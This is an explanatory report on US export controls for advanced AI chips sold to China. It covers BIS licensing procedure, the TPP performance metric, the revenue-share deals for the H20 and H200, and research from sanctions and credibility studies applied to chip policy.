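# Negotiated Export Licenses, Revenue Deals and the Credibility of AI Chip Controls

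## What are chip export controls for, and how does an export license work?

Export controls are laws that require a seller to get government permission, called an export license, before sending certain goods, software or know-how abroad. Each license covers a given item going to a given buyer for a given use. The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) grants or refuses licenses for "dual-use" goods, which have both civilian and military uses. Since October 2022 the United States has applied export controls to the advanced chips that train and run AI systems, chiefly to keep those chips out of China. Since 2025 the government has also granted some permissions in exchange for a share of the sales or a trade concession. Whether such bargains weaken the controls depends on what the controls are for and what normally determines whether a license is granted.

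### Why chips

Compute governance means steering AI development by controlling or monitoring chips and data centers. Its premise is that advanced AI requires hardware on a large scale. The biggest models use tens or hundreds of thousands of the latest chips, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), a Washington think tank. xAI's Colossus cluster had 230,000 chips in June 2025, according to the Institute for Progress' *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025).

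*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) names four properties that make AI chips practical to control. Large clusters are detectable because they fill big data centers and draw a great deal of power. Chips are excludable, meaning a government can keep them from a buyer far more easily than it can withhold data, algorithms or trained models. Computing power is easy to measure and report. Finally, a small number of firms dominate chip design, fabrication and the production of the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest circuits, so a few governments can regulate nearly the whole supply.

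Much of this gets harder after the sale, though. A company in China can rent chips in a Malaysian data center and use them over a network (remote access) without taking delivery. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that the controls assume someone can verify end use after the sale, detect diversion through third countries, and stop forbidden buyers from renting computing power or pooling weaker chips, but the controls themselves don't provide these abilities.

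### Denial, signaling and deterrence

The official purpose of chip export controls is to deny China military and surveillance capabilities. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) links the chips to weapons of mass destruction, advanced weapons and high-tech surveillance, partly through the AI models that China could train on them. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) adds the broader goal of sustaining the American lead in chips and AI while slowing China's progress.

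Export controls can limit China's AI computing power to varying degrees, depending on how many chips it can still buy. The Institute for Progress, a think tank that favors tight controls, estimated that with no exports and no smuggling, the United States would gain 21 to 49 times as much AI computing power from chips made in 2026 as China would. It estimated that unrestricted sales of one older Nvidia chip, the H200, would cut that advantage to less than seven times. These estimates vary widely because they depend on guesses about Chinese demand and about which number formats AI companies will use, but it is hard to dispute that exports would shrink the US lead while Chinese factories cannot meet domestic demand.

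An export control also signals the government's resolve. Chinese planners use it to decide how much to spend on domestic chips, allied governments whether to restrict their own firms, and chip companies which products to design. For instance, Washington negotiated with Japan and the Netherlands to align their controls on chipmaking equipment. A partner that gives up sales has reason to care whether American firms will have to do the same next year. How much anyone infers from a control depends on its credibility, which is how much others expect the government to carry it out.

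Deterring evasion is a separate aim, directed at different people. Smugglers, resellers and careless exporters weigh the profit on a forbidden sale against the chance and consequences of getting caught.

These aims can conflict. A licensed sale adds to China's computing power, but it may also take business away from smugglers. The Institute for Progress assumes in its model that China would not need to smuggle Nvidia's newest generation of chips if it could buy a version of them legally. A very small licensed sale might barely change China's capability but still affect what everyone expects of the next decision.

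### The controls of 2022 and 2023

In October 2022 BIS put new controls on advanced chips, supercomputers and chipmaking equipment bound for China. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, versions of its controlled chips with the link between chips slowed from 600 to 400 gigabytes per second. In October 2023 BIS brought those versions under the controls by switching to measures of total processing performance and performance density, and Nvidia responded with the H20. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have set up licensing for most of the world, but BIS announced four months later that it would not enforce it. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) notes that dropping the rule left the underlying legal authority intact.

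### Measuring a chip

Total processing performance (TPP) is the number on which much of the system turns. BIS defines it as

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

where MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate of multiply-accumulate steps (multiply two numbers, add a third), in trillions per second, and bit length is the size of the numbers multiplied. The 2 is there because the industry counts each such step as two operations. In practice one takes the operations per second on the data sheet and multiplies by the bit length.

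*Supercharging AI and HPC*, a product page from AMD, Nvidia's main American rival, lists the H200 at 1,978.9 trillion operations per second at 8 bits. That is 989.45 MacTOPS, so TPP is 2 × 989.45 × 8, or about 15,831. At 16 bits the chip runs half as fast, so its TPP is the same. When different bit lengths give different totals, BIS uses the highest. BIS also counts only "dense" calculations, so AMD had to halve Nvidia's published figure, which assumes that the chip can skip half the numbers because they are zeros.

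Under the October 2023 text, the strictest category covers any chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more. It also covers chips with a TPP of 1,600 or more and a performance density (TPP divided by chip area in square millimeters) of at least 5.92. The density test is meant to cover small, efficient chips that a buyer could combine. A second category covers some weaker data-center chips below those thresholds.

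In *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026) calculated that policy changes would shrink the performance gap between controlled and exportable chips from 23.6 times to 3.54 times. If these are ratios of TPP and the H200 is the newly exportable chip, they imply a TPP of about 56,000 for Nvidia's best chip of 2025 and just under 2,400 for the H20. The H20 figure is plausible because 2,400 is one of the 2023 thresholds, and Nvidia designed the H20 to stay below them.

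| Chip | Approximate TPP | What it is |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia B300 | 56,000 (inferred) | Flagship of the Blackwell generation |
| Nvidia B30A | 28,000 (inferred) | Blackwell version for China, which President Trump declined to allow |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | AMD's counterpart to the H200 |
| Nvidia H200 | 15,831 | Best chip of the earlier Hopper generation |
| Nvidia H20 | just under 2,400 (inferred) | Hopper chip cut down for China |
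| AMD MI308 | comparable to the H20 | MI300 cut down for China |

The B30A figure is based on *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* (Adamson, Khan and colleagues, 2025), which cites reports that the chip delivers half the B300's performance at half the price. Asia Times describes the MI308 as a downgraded MI300 comparable to the H20, which is enough for a rough ranking but not a figure.

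TPP somewhat overstates the performance of Blackwell chips. They can calculate with 4-bit numbers, which Hopper chips cannot, and the B300 runs three times as fast at 4 bits as at 8. If TPP were counted at 8 bits, the B300 would score about 37,000 and the B30A about 19,000, which would put the B30A below the MI325X. In December 2025 the Institute for Progress thought that most training did not yet use the 4-bit format. TPP also leaves out memory bandwidth, the speed at which a chip can fetch data. Bandwidth usually limits how fast a chip can run a finished model, and the H20 is better at this work than its place in the table suggests.

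Limiting the performance of each chip also doesn't limit the total computing power a buyer can assemble. The same think tank estimates that Chinese labs with unrestricted access to H200s could build training clusters as powerful as American ones for around 50% more money.

### From application to shipment

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA) lets BIS keep a list of controlled items, require licenses for them and forbid unlicensed exports. It also exempts BIS from the usual duty to publish a proposed rule and take comments first. BIS can therefore change a licensing policy immediately, as it did in January 2026.

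An exporter first classifies the chip by finding its entry on the control list, usually 3A090 for advanced AI chips. Exporters can classify their own products or ask BIS, which has 14 days to answer.

The next step is to check whether the sale needs a license, which depends on the destination, the use, and where the buyer and its parent company are headquartered. Sales to China and other countries under a US arms embargo need one, as do sales to a longer list of countries that BIS extended in November 2026 to places such as Malaysia and Singapore, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Morrison Foerster.

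The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) then reviews the application under the process set out in its *Part 750*. It examines the item, the stated use, the reliability of each party and any available intelligence. Within nine days of registering the application, BIS must approve it, give notice that it intends to deny it, return it, or refer it to other departments. Defense and State are the departments mainly concerned with the "regional stability" controls that cover AI chips, while Energy mostly looks at nuclear risks. Each department has 30 days to recommend approval or denial, and one that doesn't respond is treated as having no objection.

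If the departments disagree, the case goes to an interagency Operating Committee, whose chair decides. A department that loses there can appeal to a more senior committee, then to a board under the Commerce Secretary, and finally to the President. The whole process has a limit of 90 days, not counting time officials spend checking out the buyer, seeking assurances from a foreign government or negotiating changes with the applicant.

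Reviewers decide each application under a licensing policy. Under a presumption of denial, they refuse unless there is a strong reason to approve. Under case-by-case review, they judge the application on its facts, with no starting presumption. Sales to China of chips in the 3A090 entry fell under the presumption of denial until the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) moved some of them to case-by-case review in its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). The change covers chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The MI325X's TPP is only 81 points below the limit, so BIS probably had products like it in mind.

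Under case-by-case review, BIS could approve some applications or none. Mortlock, Mosman and colleagues (2026), in *BIS Paves the Way for Chip Exports to China*, a note by lawyers at Willkie Farr & Gallagher, expected BIS to approve at least some, whereas before the change rejection had been highly likely. They also quote Senator Elizabeth Warren, who concluded from the rule's text that BIS, acting in good faith, would not approve a single H200 license, because American demand for AI chips already exceeded supply.

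An approval usually carries conditions, and the January 2026 rule sets many for H200-class chips. An independent American laboratory must test a sample from each shipment. The buyer must screen its customers and keep military users from accessing the chips remotely, and the exporter must give BIS a list of remote users in China and seven other countries. Exports of a given chip to China, measured by total TPP, may not exceed half of what American customers have received. If BIS intends to refuse a license, it must give its reasons and name any changes that would lead it to reconsider. The applicant then has 20 days to respond.

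After shipment, BIS can revoke a license without notice, and a license based on a false statement is void from the day it was issued. BIS also makes visits, called end-use checks, to see whether the goods are where they should be. These checks are the weakest step in the process for China, where the Congressional Research Service reports that BIS has had trouble inspecting licensed buyers.

### Ordinary discretion and negotiated exceptions

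Officials have a lot of latitude over export licenses, and they mostly use it to judge the risk of a particular sale. They might use this ordinary discretion to refuse one Chinese buyer because of its military ties and approve another with a clean record and a secure data center. A negotiated exception, by contrast, is a license or waiver granted in exchange for something other than lower security risk, such as money, investment or a trade concession.

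The regular licensing procedure provides for negotiation, so the important difference between negotiated conditions is whether they reduce the risk. A laboratory test or a list of remote users makes it less likely that a chip will end up serving the Chinese military unnoticed. Under terms reached in August 2025, the U.S. government was to receive 15% of the proceeds from sales of the H20 and MI308. That payment does not reduce the risk, because it does not change what the chips can do.

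Some cases are hard to classify. The cap at half of American volume is unrelated to any buyer's conduct, but it protects the American lead in computing power, so it is an ordinary condition. In July 2025 BIS dropped a license requirement on chip-design software after China agreed to resume licensing rare earth magnets for American firms. That was a negotiated exception, because the magnets did not make the software safer in Chinese hands. A negotiated exception can still be a good trade, and someone worried about American factories running out of magnets could defend this one on security grounds.

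The H200 decision is harder to judge because it combined a fee with a strategic justification. According to JD Supra, a legal news site, President Trump announced in December 2025 that he would allow the sales in exchange for a 25% fee. The rule, with its security conditions, came five weeks later. Jeffrey Kessler, head of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), said in a BIS press release that sales "under controlled conditions will strengthen the American technology ecosystem." The fee bought the license if officials would have refused the sales without it, but not if they believed Kessler's reason and would have approved the sales for nothing. Outsiders can rarely find out which is true, because the law generally requires BIS to keep licensing information confidential unless the agency finds that releasing it serves the national interest.

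## What makes an export control credible, and what does sanctions research show?

Because most licensing information is confidential, foreign governments and companies have to judge a control's credibility from what they can see, such as how much it costs American firms and what officials did the last time it became inconvenient to keep. Economists and political scientists have studied such judgments for decades, mostly in the context of inflation, military threats and economic sanctions. Of these, sanctions are the most similar to chip controls. They disrupt trade with a country to change its policy, and there have been enough of them for statistical study.

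### Costly signals

Observers learn little from a threat with no downside, because a government that doesn't mean it would make it too. Suppose keeping a year's worth of chips out of China is worth 8 to a determined government and 3 to a half-hearted one, and a ban costs American firms 5 in lost sales. If both governments care about those sales, only the determined one imposes the ban, so observers can tell which kind of government they face. If the ban cost only 1, both would impose it and observers would learn nothing.

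On this view, Nvidia's lost sales help make the ban believable. Senator Warren argued that American demand for AI chips already exceeded supply. If she was right, Nvidia could sell at home most of what it didn't sell to China, so in 2026 the ban cost it little and was weak evidence of resolve. Lifting the ban is stronger evidence of the government's priorities. Giving up a ban that costs so little suggests that the government puts a low value on denying China the chips, or that it wants something else from the sale.

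A target may doubt that a government will go on hurting its own firms. *Sanctions*, by the economists Jonathan Eaton and Maxim Engers, uses game theory, the mathematics of decisions that depend on what others do, to show that sanctions that harm both sides can still extract concessions. The threat alone can be enough when the penalty depends on what the target does next. *Costly Interference* models a sanctions dispute as a mix of bargaining and a war of attrition. In that model, the costs to the sender (the country imposing sanctions) and the chance that the target gives in rise together. Both papers assume idealized players who calculate well, so they show that pressure that hurts the sender can be rational, but not that it usually works.

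The lost sales that demonstrate a government's resolve also give it a continuing incentive to lift the ban. In the example above, the government that gave up 5 this year can have 5 next year by ending it.

### The commitment problem

A commitment problem is the difficulty of promising to keep a policy that one will later be tempted to drop. Kydland and Prescott gave the classic account in *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977), which contributed to their 2004 Nobel Prize in economics. One of their examples is a flood plain where the government would rather nobody built houses. If people believed the government would never build dams, they would stay away. But they know that once the houses are there, protecting them will be sensible, so they build, and the government then builds the dams.

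Their patent example is the opposite case. Once an invention exists, society benefits most if everyone can copy it. But if the government allowed copying every time, people would soon invent less.

The general argument needs only two periods. Let π₁ and π₂ be the government's policy in each period, x₁ and x₂ what private firms do, and S how well things turn out overall. Firms look ahead, so x₁ depends partly on the π₂ they expect. An official who waits until the second period takes x₁ as given, and picks the π₂ at which no small change would improve S:

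∂S/∂π₂ + (∂S/∂x₂)(∂x₂/∂π₂) = 0

The best plan made at the start satisfies a longer condition:

∂S/∂π₂ + (∂S/∂x₂)(∂x₂/∂π₂) + (∂x₁/∂π₂)[∂S/∂x₁ + (∂S/∂x₂)(∂x₂/∂x₁)] = 0

The extra term is the effect of expected future policy on what firms do now. By the second period, firms have already acted, so the official has no reason to count that effect. Firms can work this out in advance, and the better plan fails because nobody believes it. This can happen even when officials are competent and honest and each decision is the best available at the time.

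Export controls fit this pattern closely. The United States wants Japanese and Dutch firms to turn down Chinese orders for chipmaking equipment (x₁), and they are more willing to if they expect American firms to stay out of the market next year (π₂). But once the allies have turned the orders down, the United States could profit by letting its own firms take them. The allies can see this, so they have a reason not to refuse the orders. As in the flood plain example, an American chip company that expects officials to give way can design a product for China and build up stock. Refusing a license would then mean a large write-off for the company.

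Kydland and Prescott recommended simple rules, so that everyone can tell when a policymaker departs from them, and institutions that make the rules slow to change except in emergencies. They suggested that Congress could legislate monetary and fiscal rules that take effect only after two years. A delay that long would have weakened chip controls. BIS closed the A800 and H800 loophole in October 2023, and with a two-year wait, those chips would have stayed legal to export until October 2025. Their proof also assumes that policymakers understand the effects of their actions, while chip regulators are often guessing what engineers will do next. This is a serious argument for discretion, but it supports discretion to fix a control more than discretion to sell exceptions to it.

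Domestic political agreement can also make a promise last. Bell et al. (2023) credit it with giving long-term credibility to American deals and commitments on nuclear nonproliferation. But that agreement can weaken. One reviewer in a forum published by ISSF, which covers international security research, cited President Trump's overturning of the Iran nuclear deal as evidence of how tempting it is to abandon a commitment made by a president of the other party.

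### Four audiences

The rival state, allied governments, exporters and smugglers all watch the same controls, but they don't all need to predict the same thing.

Chinese planners need to forecast U.S. export policy many years ahead, because a chip factory takes years to build and longer to pay for itself. A single license matters to them mainly as a clue to what Washington will allow later. They also have to judge whether promised supplies will keep coming.

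Allies care whether they will bear the losses alone. Their participation matters because each additional country that joins sanctions generally leaves the target with fewer alternative suppliers, as the Washington think tank CNAS (2019) explains. Yet *Bargaining, Enforcement, and Multilateral Sanctions* (Drezner, 2000) noted that repeated statistical tests had found either no link or a negative one between international cooperation and the success of sanctions. Drezner attributed the failures to enforcement problems and backsliding after the coalition had formed, rather than to hard bargaining with the target. A partner that suspects others of backsliding has less reason to police its own firms.

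Exporters need to know which products they will be able to sell when a design is finished, two or three years from now. They also have some influence over what they will be allowed to sell. If a company sees a competitor negotiate an exception, it will reasonably spend more on negotiating and less on complying with the spirit of the rule.

Smugglers look only as far ahead as the next shipment, so they should care more about prosecutions than about licensing policy.

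One decision can therefore affect the four groups differently. A license for H200 sales may lead Chinese planners to expect more licenses and Nvidia to plan another chip for China, while an ally may wonder why its own firms are still forgoing sales there. For smugglers, the license mostly reduces demand for smuggled H200s, without changing the odds that customs officers will inspect their next shipment of Blackwell chips.

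### When a credible ban speeds up substitution

Among these audiences, only the rival state has a way of making the control matter less by believing in it. Imagine a Chinese AI firm that can spend 4 on switching to domestic chips. The switch returns 10 if the American ban lasts and 0 if Washington lifts it, since the firm could then have bought better chips from Nvidia. Let p be the odds the firm puts on the ban lasting. Its expected profit is

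10p − 4

which is positive when p is above 0.4. At 30% the firm expects to lose 1, so it waits. At 70% it expects to gain 3, so it invests.

A more credible ban therefore denies China more chips, because exporters stop designing for the Chinese market, allies have more reason to join, and fewer middlemen build a business on the hope that the rules will soften. It also pushes more Chinese firms past the 40% mark and into buying domestic chips, which gives Chinese chipmakers the revenue and practice they need to improve.

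Whether a ban denies China more computing power than it provokes China to produce depends heavily on the time horizon. Suppose the ban keeps out 10 units of computing power a year, and the extra investment it provokes adds 2 units of domestic output in the first year, 4 in the second, and 2 more each year after that. The extra output matches what the ban denies in the fifth year. By the end of the ninth, both running totals are 90 and China is no worse off overall. If domestic output grows half as fast, those dates move to the tenth and nineteenth years. Someone who expects the next few years to decide the competition in AI should therefore want a credible ban, while someone planning for a 20-year rivalry has more reason to worry about the domestic production it provokes. That worry is the most respectable argument for selling chips to China.

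The argument's weakness is that the return of 0 applies only if lifting the ban gives the firm all the Nvidia chips it wants, for as long as it wants them. Suppose instead that Washington grants licenses in small batches and might stop at any time, so that domestic chips would still return 5 as a backup. The expected return is now 10p + 5(1 − p), or 5 + 5p. That is more than 4 for any p, so the firm invests even if it is certain that Washington will lift the ban. Sales discourage substitution only if the buyer trusts the supply, and a government that often reverses itself will find it hard to earn that trust.

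Beijing can also change the firm's calculation. If it pays half the cost of switching in the original example, the firm invests whenever p is above 20%, and American credibility matters over a narrower range.

In the short run, Washington would benefit most from a ban that lasts even though nobody expects it to, because Chinese firms would keep waiting for Nvidia chips that never came. This would be hard to sustain because the firms would notice after a year or two that the ban wasn't ending, and in the meantime allies and exporters would have been planning for it to end soon.

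Some evidence suggests that governments consider whether a target could trade elsewhere before they impose sanctions. In *Sanctions and Alternate Markets*, Peksen and Peterson (2016) studied American sanctions from 1950 to 2005 and found that the United States was less likely to sanction countries that could more easily redirect their trade. They measured this ease by the combined economic capabilities of a country's allies. Chips are unusual because few other countries could replace American supply, so a target's main alternative is to make its own.

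### Threats that work unseen

Sanctions have a poor reputation. In the standard data set, by Hufbauer, Schott and Elliott, their success rate was 34% for 1900 to 1990, and the political scientist Robert Pape cut this to about 5% after re-examining the same cases. But if a target expects the sender to follow through and would rather concede than suffer, it should concede before any sanctions begin. Researchers who count only imposed sanctions miss these early successes and see mostly the stubborn targets. This is a selection effect, a misleading result caused by how cases enter the sample.

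Drezner (2003), in *The Hidden Hand of Economic Coercion*, tested the idea on disputes where American law required officials to make threats formally, so that even the successful threats left a record. He combined existing data on 195 episodes: trade barriers from 1975 to 1994, labor standards in developing countries since 1988, and environmental rules since the mid-1970s. A concession counted as significant only if the target actually carried it out. This is how the cases break down:

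| Dispute | Threats | Significant concession before sanctions | No significant concession, no sanctions | Sanctions imposed | Significant concession after sanctions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trade | 86 | 40 | 31 | 15 | 5 |
| Labor | 33 | 15 | 11 | 7 | 0 |
| Environment | 76 | 35 | 3 | 38 | 20 |
| Total | 195 | 90 | 45 | 60 | 25 |

Drezner found that economic pressure succeeded in 67% of the 135 cases that ended at the threat stage and in 42% of the 60 cases in which the United States imposed sanctions. The gap is statistically significant overall, but in the trade cases alone it narrowly misses even the loosest conventional standard for significance. The gap supports his main claim that studies of imposed sanctions understate what economic pressure achieves.

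The same numbers give little sign that a record of carrying out threats makes new threats more credible. When a target failed to make a significant concession, the United States went on to impose sanctions 93% of the time in environmental disputes, 39% in labor disputes and 33% in trade disputes. If targets had responded to that record, they should have given in to environmental threats much more readily, but the share of threats that won a significant concession before any sanctions was 45% to 47% in all three areas. Once environmental sanctions were imposed, 20 of the 38 targets made significant concessions, often within days. Elizabeth DeSombre, who compiled the environmental cases, suggests that these targets had realized the threat was not a bluff. Three groups of very different disputes can't settle much, but the results are consistent with many governments not believing a threat until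 sanctions are imposed.

Drezner answered the objection that disputes over tuna nets and tariffs reveal little about national security by noting that most of the security cases in the standard data also involve modest demands. He also cited Russia's sanctions in the 1990s. His own search for both threats and sanctions found 39 cases with a 59% success rate, while the standard data listed five with a 40% success rate.

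Nicholas Miller found a similar pattern in a field closer to chips. In *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014), he argues that the threat of sanctions became credible in the late 1970s, when Congress wrote it into law and the United States began to use sanctions regularly against countries seeking nuclear weapons. He finds that sanctions since then have failed to stop nuclear programs already under way but have deterred other countries from starting one. The governments that went ahead were presumably those least worried about sanctions, which is why the sanctions actually imposed looked so ineffective. Reviewers of Miller's later book in the ISSF forum suggested another explanation, that controls on the supply of nuclear technology were partly responsible. That explanation is at least as interesting for chip controls, because it attributes part of the effect to withholding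 the technology itself.

In *Success of economic sanctions threats*, Walentek, Broere and colleagues tested three explanations for what makes a threat effective: the economic cost to the target, the target's uncertainty about the sender's resolve, and the political damage to a leader who makes a public threat and doesn't carry it out. They found that threats work much better when the sanctions would cost the target more, so credibility can't make up for a lack of economic harm.

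### Why governments go easy on their own firms

A government that imposes a restriction still has to make its own companies obey it. Bapat and Kwon's *When Are Sanctions Effective?* (2014) also uses a game-theoretic model, and shows that governments often have an incentive not to enforce their own sanctions laws, because enforcement can reduce their firms' market share.

A government that imposes sanctions faces a dilemma in enforcing them. If it enforces them strictly and a foreign competitor steps in, the target still gets its goods, and the government's own firms lose business they may not win back. If it ignores violations, its firms keep the customer, but the sanctions do little. A government can therefore be sincere when it announces a restriction and still enforce it halfheartedly, without anyone deciding to abandon the policy.

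This qualifies the theory of costly signals. Large losses to domestic firms are good evidence of resolve only if the firms actually bear them. When officials quietly tolerate evasion, the real losses are smaller than the announced ones. People who know the trade well, especially exporters, can tell, and foreign governments will often find out later from import figures or their own companies.

How well the model applies depends on whether a competitor is available. The most advanced AI chips had hardly any competitors in 2022, so strict enforcement gave up little business in China to rivals. Each improvement in Chinese chips raises the market share that American firms stand to lose and strengthens the incentive to enforce less. A credible ban that speeds up the switch to Chinese chips may therefore weaken its own enforcement some years later.

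### Does past conduct matter?

The argument so far depends on observers learning from a government's past actions. Political scientists have debated for decades whether observers do this, mainly in the context of war.

In the traditional view, associated with Thomas Schelling, a country that backs down in one dispute invites challenges in others. Daryl Press (2005) tested this view against decisions by Nazi leaders in the 1930s and American officials during the Cold War, and found no evidence that they predicted an opponent's behavior from its record of backing down. Instead, they asked whether the opponent had the power to act and enough at stake to want to. Applied to chips, his view implies that Beijing would look at Washington's current interests, such as its lead in AI and its dependence on rare earth magnets, and give little weight to last year's exceptions.

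Alex Weisiger and Keren Yarhi-Milo (2015), who also summarized their case for general readers in War on the Rocks, disagree. They think Press looked for evidence in the wrong place, because past conduct shapes beliefs about a country's interests before a crisis begins. By the time leaders are arguing about an opponent's interests, they have already taken its record into account and don't need to mention it. Argentina's leaders, for example, concluded from Suez and Rhodesia that Britain would not fight over a colonial question, and in 1982 they invaded the Falkland Islands. This reasoning would not appear in the records of the crisis that followed.

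To test the idea, they used a data set of 2,332 militarized disputes between 1816 and 2001, ranging from threats of force to full wars. For each pair of countries in each year, they checked whether one had started a dispute with the other. They counted a country as having a bad reputation if it had recently yielded without using force, and they assumed this effect faded to nothing over ten years. They also accounted for military strength, distance, alliances, type of government and how many disputes the country had recently been in.

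A country that had yielded the year before was more than twice as likely to face a new challenge as one that hadn't yielded in ten years. Excluding challenges from the country that had won the earlier dispute reduced the increase from over 100% to about 60%, so bystanders also drew conclusions, though weaker ones. Backing down over territory made a new territorial challenge more than 15 times as likely, while backing down over something else had a much smaller effect that was not statistically significant. Replacing the leader who had yielded made no detectable difference.

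These are correlations, and a country that yields may be weak in ways the data don't capture. The result held in a version that compared each pair of countries only with itself over time, which rules out a constant weakness as the explanation. But a country could still have become weaker, yielded, and then attracted challenges because it was still weak.

Skeptics still question how much reputation matters. Todd Sechser, a political scientist at the University of Virginia, found that carrying out threats brings few reputational benefits and seems to have considerable drawbacks. War on the Rocks' *Doubling Down on Reputation* (2016) opens with the Russian editor Fyodor Lukyanov rejecting the idea that President Obama's decision not to bomb Syria in 2013 encouraged President Putin to invade Ukraine. Lukyanov said the two crises were unrelated. His example weakens Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo's case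 less than it seems to, because their results suggest that lessons from one dispute carry over poorly to dissimilar ones.

The most relevant study for chip controls is about sanctions. Earlier researchers often assumed that empty threats damage a sender's reputation. *Sending a Message* (Peterson 2013) tested this by examining how later targets responded. Peterson found evidence that countries facing an American threat revise their expectations according to how the United States treated others that resisted, and that a recent retreat makes the next threat less likely to succeed. He found weaker evidence that imposing sanctions on one country makes the next more willing to give in. If that asymmetry holds for chips, a conspicuous exception would harm credibility more than a conspicuous refusal would help it.

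Press and Peterson may both be partly right. A leader deciding whether to risk war has good reason to study the opponent's present interests closely. A company deciding where to build a data center has less information and less at stake, so it may rely more on the licensing record, which is easy to check.

### From sanctions threats to technology denial

A sanctions threat succeeds when the target changes its policy and the sender never has to act. The October 2022 chip controls were meant to keep chips out of China, which they could do only by being in force, and China could not avoid them by giving in. The weak record of imposed sanctions and the better record of threats are therefore both poor evidence of whether the controls work. Drezner's findings apply more directly when Washington treats a control as something to trade, as it did in 2025 with chip-design software and rare earth magnets.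 The target then also has to believe that the pressure will stop if it complies (assurance), a condition that Cebul and his co-authors stress for threats in general.

Drezner's own theory suggests that the controls are unlikely to win concessions from China. He reviews a model in which governments impose sanctions, rather than settling beforehand, when the demand is hard to divide and both sides expect more conflict. Each side then fears that conceding now will weaken it in the next dispute. The United States and China fit this description well, and the model predicts a long deadlock in which the sanctions stay in place and the target refuses to concede. If the controls are meant to deny China advanced chips, however, such a deadlock is roughly what their designers wanted.

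China had a large chip industry before 2022, so it is more like the countries in Miller's study whose nuclear programs were already under way, which sanctions failed to stop. A government in Southeast Asia or the Gulf that is deciding how closely to police chip resellers is more like the countries that had not yet started. It depends on access to American technology and has not yet settled its policy, so a credible threat to cut it off might well work. If so, much of the benefit of credible controls would come from third countries and would be hard to observe, just as it is hard to observe nuclear programs that were never started.

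The research on sanctions enforcement needs the least adjustment to apply to export controls. Bapat and Kwon's model covers the relationship among a government, its firms and their foreign competitors, which is much the same whether officials want to punish a country or keep a technology from it.

The findings on reputation are the hardest to apply to export controls, because most of the evidence comes from military confrontations. If Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo's pattern holds for trade, a chip exception should affect expectations about the next chip decision far more than expectations about Taiwan, and a new president would inherit the old one's record. But the reason for a chip license can be unclear, which is rare in their data. A country that yields to a military threat does so publicly, and the meaning is fairly plain. BIS could approve a sale because it now considers the risk lower, or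 in return for a payment or a concession elsewhere, and each reason would justify a different forecast.

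## Which AI chips has Washington agreed to let China buy, and on what terms?

In April 2025 the US government blocked a chip that Nvidia had weakened to comply with American export rules. By January 2026 it was inviting license applications for a chip with more than six times the computing capacity. In between, it twice asked for a share of the sales. People have given different reasons for these decisions, and those reasons lead to quite different guesses about what the government will allow next.

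### The H20 ban and its reversal

Nvidia designed the H20 to stay under the thresholds that BIS set in October 2023. In April 2025 the company disclosed that Washington had blocked the chip's sale to China anyway, and it took a $5.5 billion charge on the unsold stock (Gordon, 2025, *U.S.-China chip war*, Fortune). This showed exporters that Washington could block a chip built for China even if it stayed under the published thresholds.

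The ban lasted about three months. In mid-July Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, announced in Beijing that the US government had approved H20 shipments. On the same day, AMD confirmed that it could keep exporting its comparable chip, the MI308, according to Geopolitechs' *China’s Mixed Reactions to the H20 Ban Lift*.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick gave a strategic reason for the decision, saying he wanted to sell enough of the H20, which he called Nvidia's "fourth-best" chip, for Chinese developers to "get addicted to the American technology stack." Ray Wang, a semiconductor researcher at the Futurum Group, told Gordon that the decision was part of a trade truce with Beijing. Lutnick's explanation implies that China can expect better chips whenever Nvidia's newest products pull further ahead, while Wang's implies that China gets chips when it has something to offer, such as rare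 earths. The speed of the reversal favors Wang's explanation, since neither the H20 nor its place in Nvidia's range can have changed much in three months.

On August 11 President Trump confirmed that Nvidia and AMD would give the government 15% of their revenue from H20 and MI308 sales in China. The companies had agreed to this over the weekend, almost four weeks after Huang's announcement. Wang saw the payment as an add-on to raise revenue, and the timing supports him, because the government had publicly agreed to the sales before the 15% deal. But public agreement is not a license, and Gordon describes the companies as paying in exchange for the licenses themselves. Washington may have agreed to the sales for other reasons and then charged the companies for the licenses.

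The analysts Gordon interviewed mostly expected the deal to be a one-off. Chris Miller, author of the history *Chip War*, predicted that objections from Congress, the press and the bureaucracy would discourage any further weakening of the controls. But Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called the deal a "beta test" and asked "why not expand it?" Within four months the President did expand the deal, agreeing to let China buy a much stronger chip in return for a larger share of the revenue.

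### The H200 and the 25% rate

On December 8, 2025, Trump announced that Nvidia could ship the H200 to "approved customers" in China if the United States received 25%. He had discussed the decision with advisers for weeks, and he said President Xi Jinping had responded favorably when told of it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia Wins Trump's Approval to Sell H200 AI Chips in China* (2025). Nvidia's newer Blackwell and Rubin chips stayed off limits. Trump had suggested in August that he might allow a cut-down Blackwell, but so far he has not.

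A year later, on December 1, 2026, Huang told House members how the rate came about during more than 11 hours of closed-door questioning. The committees released a 253-page transcript three days later. Some November news stories call him Nvidia's former chief executive because he resigned on November 12, but the board reinstated him on November 23 (Stanciuc 2026, *‘I can’t wait to get back to work’*), so he testified as chief executive.

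By Huang's account, Trump first asked for 50% of the proceeds from H200 sales in China. Huang thought that was too high and suggested 15%, the rate Nvidia and AMD had already accepted for the less capable H20 and MI308. "And then when he decided 25 percent, I accepted that," Huang said in testimony quoted by Newsweek (Cameron, 2026, *Trump initially demanded 50% of Nvidia's China chip sales, CEO says*).

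Huang told Representative Gregory Meeks, the top Democrat on the Foreign Affairs Committee, that Nvidia would have found it very hard to make a profit at 50%. The testimony shows that the President personally negotiated the charge with the company that would pay it, before BIS had written the conditions that were supposed to make the sales safe. The haggling doesn't prove that the money bought the permission, since a government that already thought the sale was safe might also charge as much as it could.

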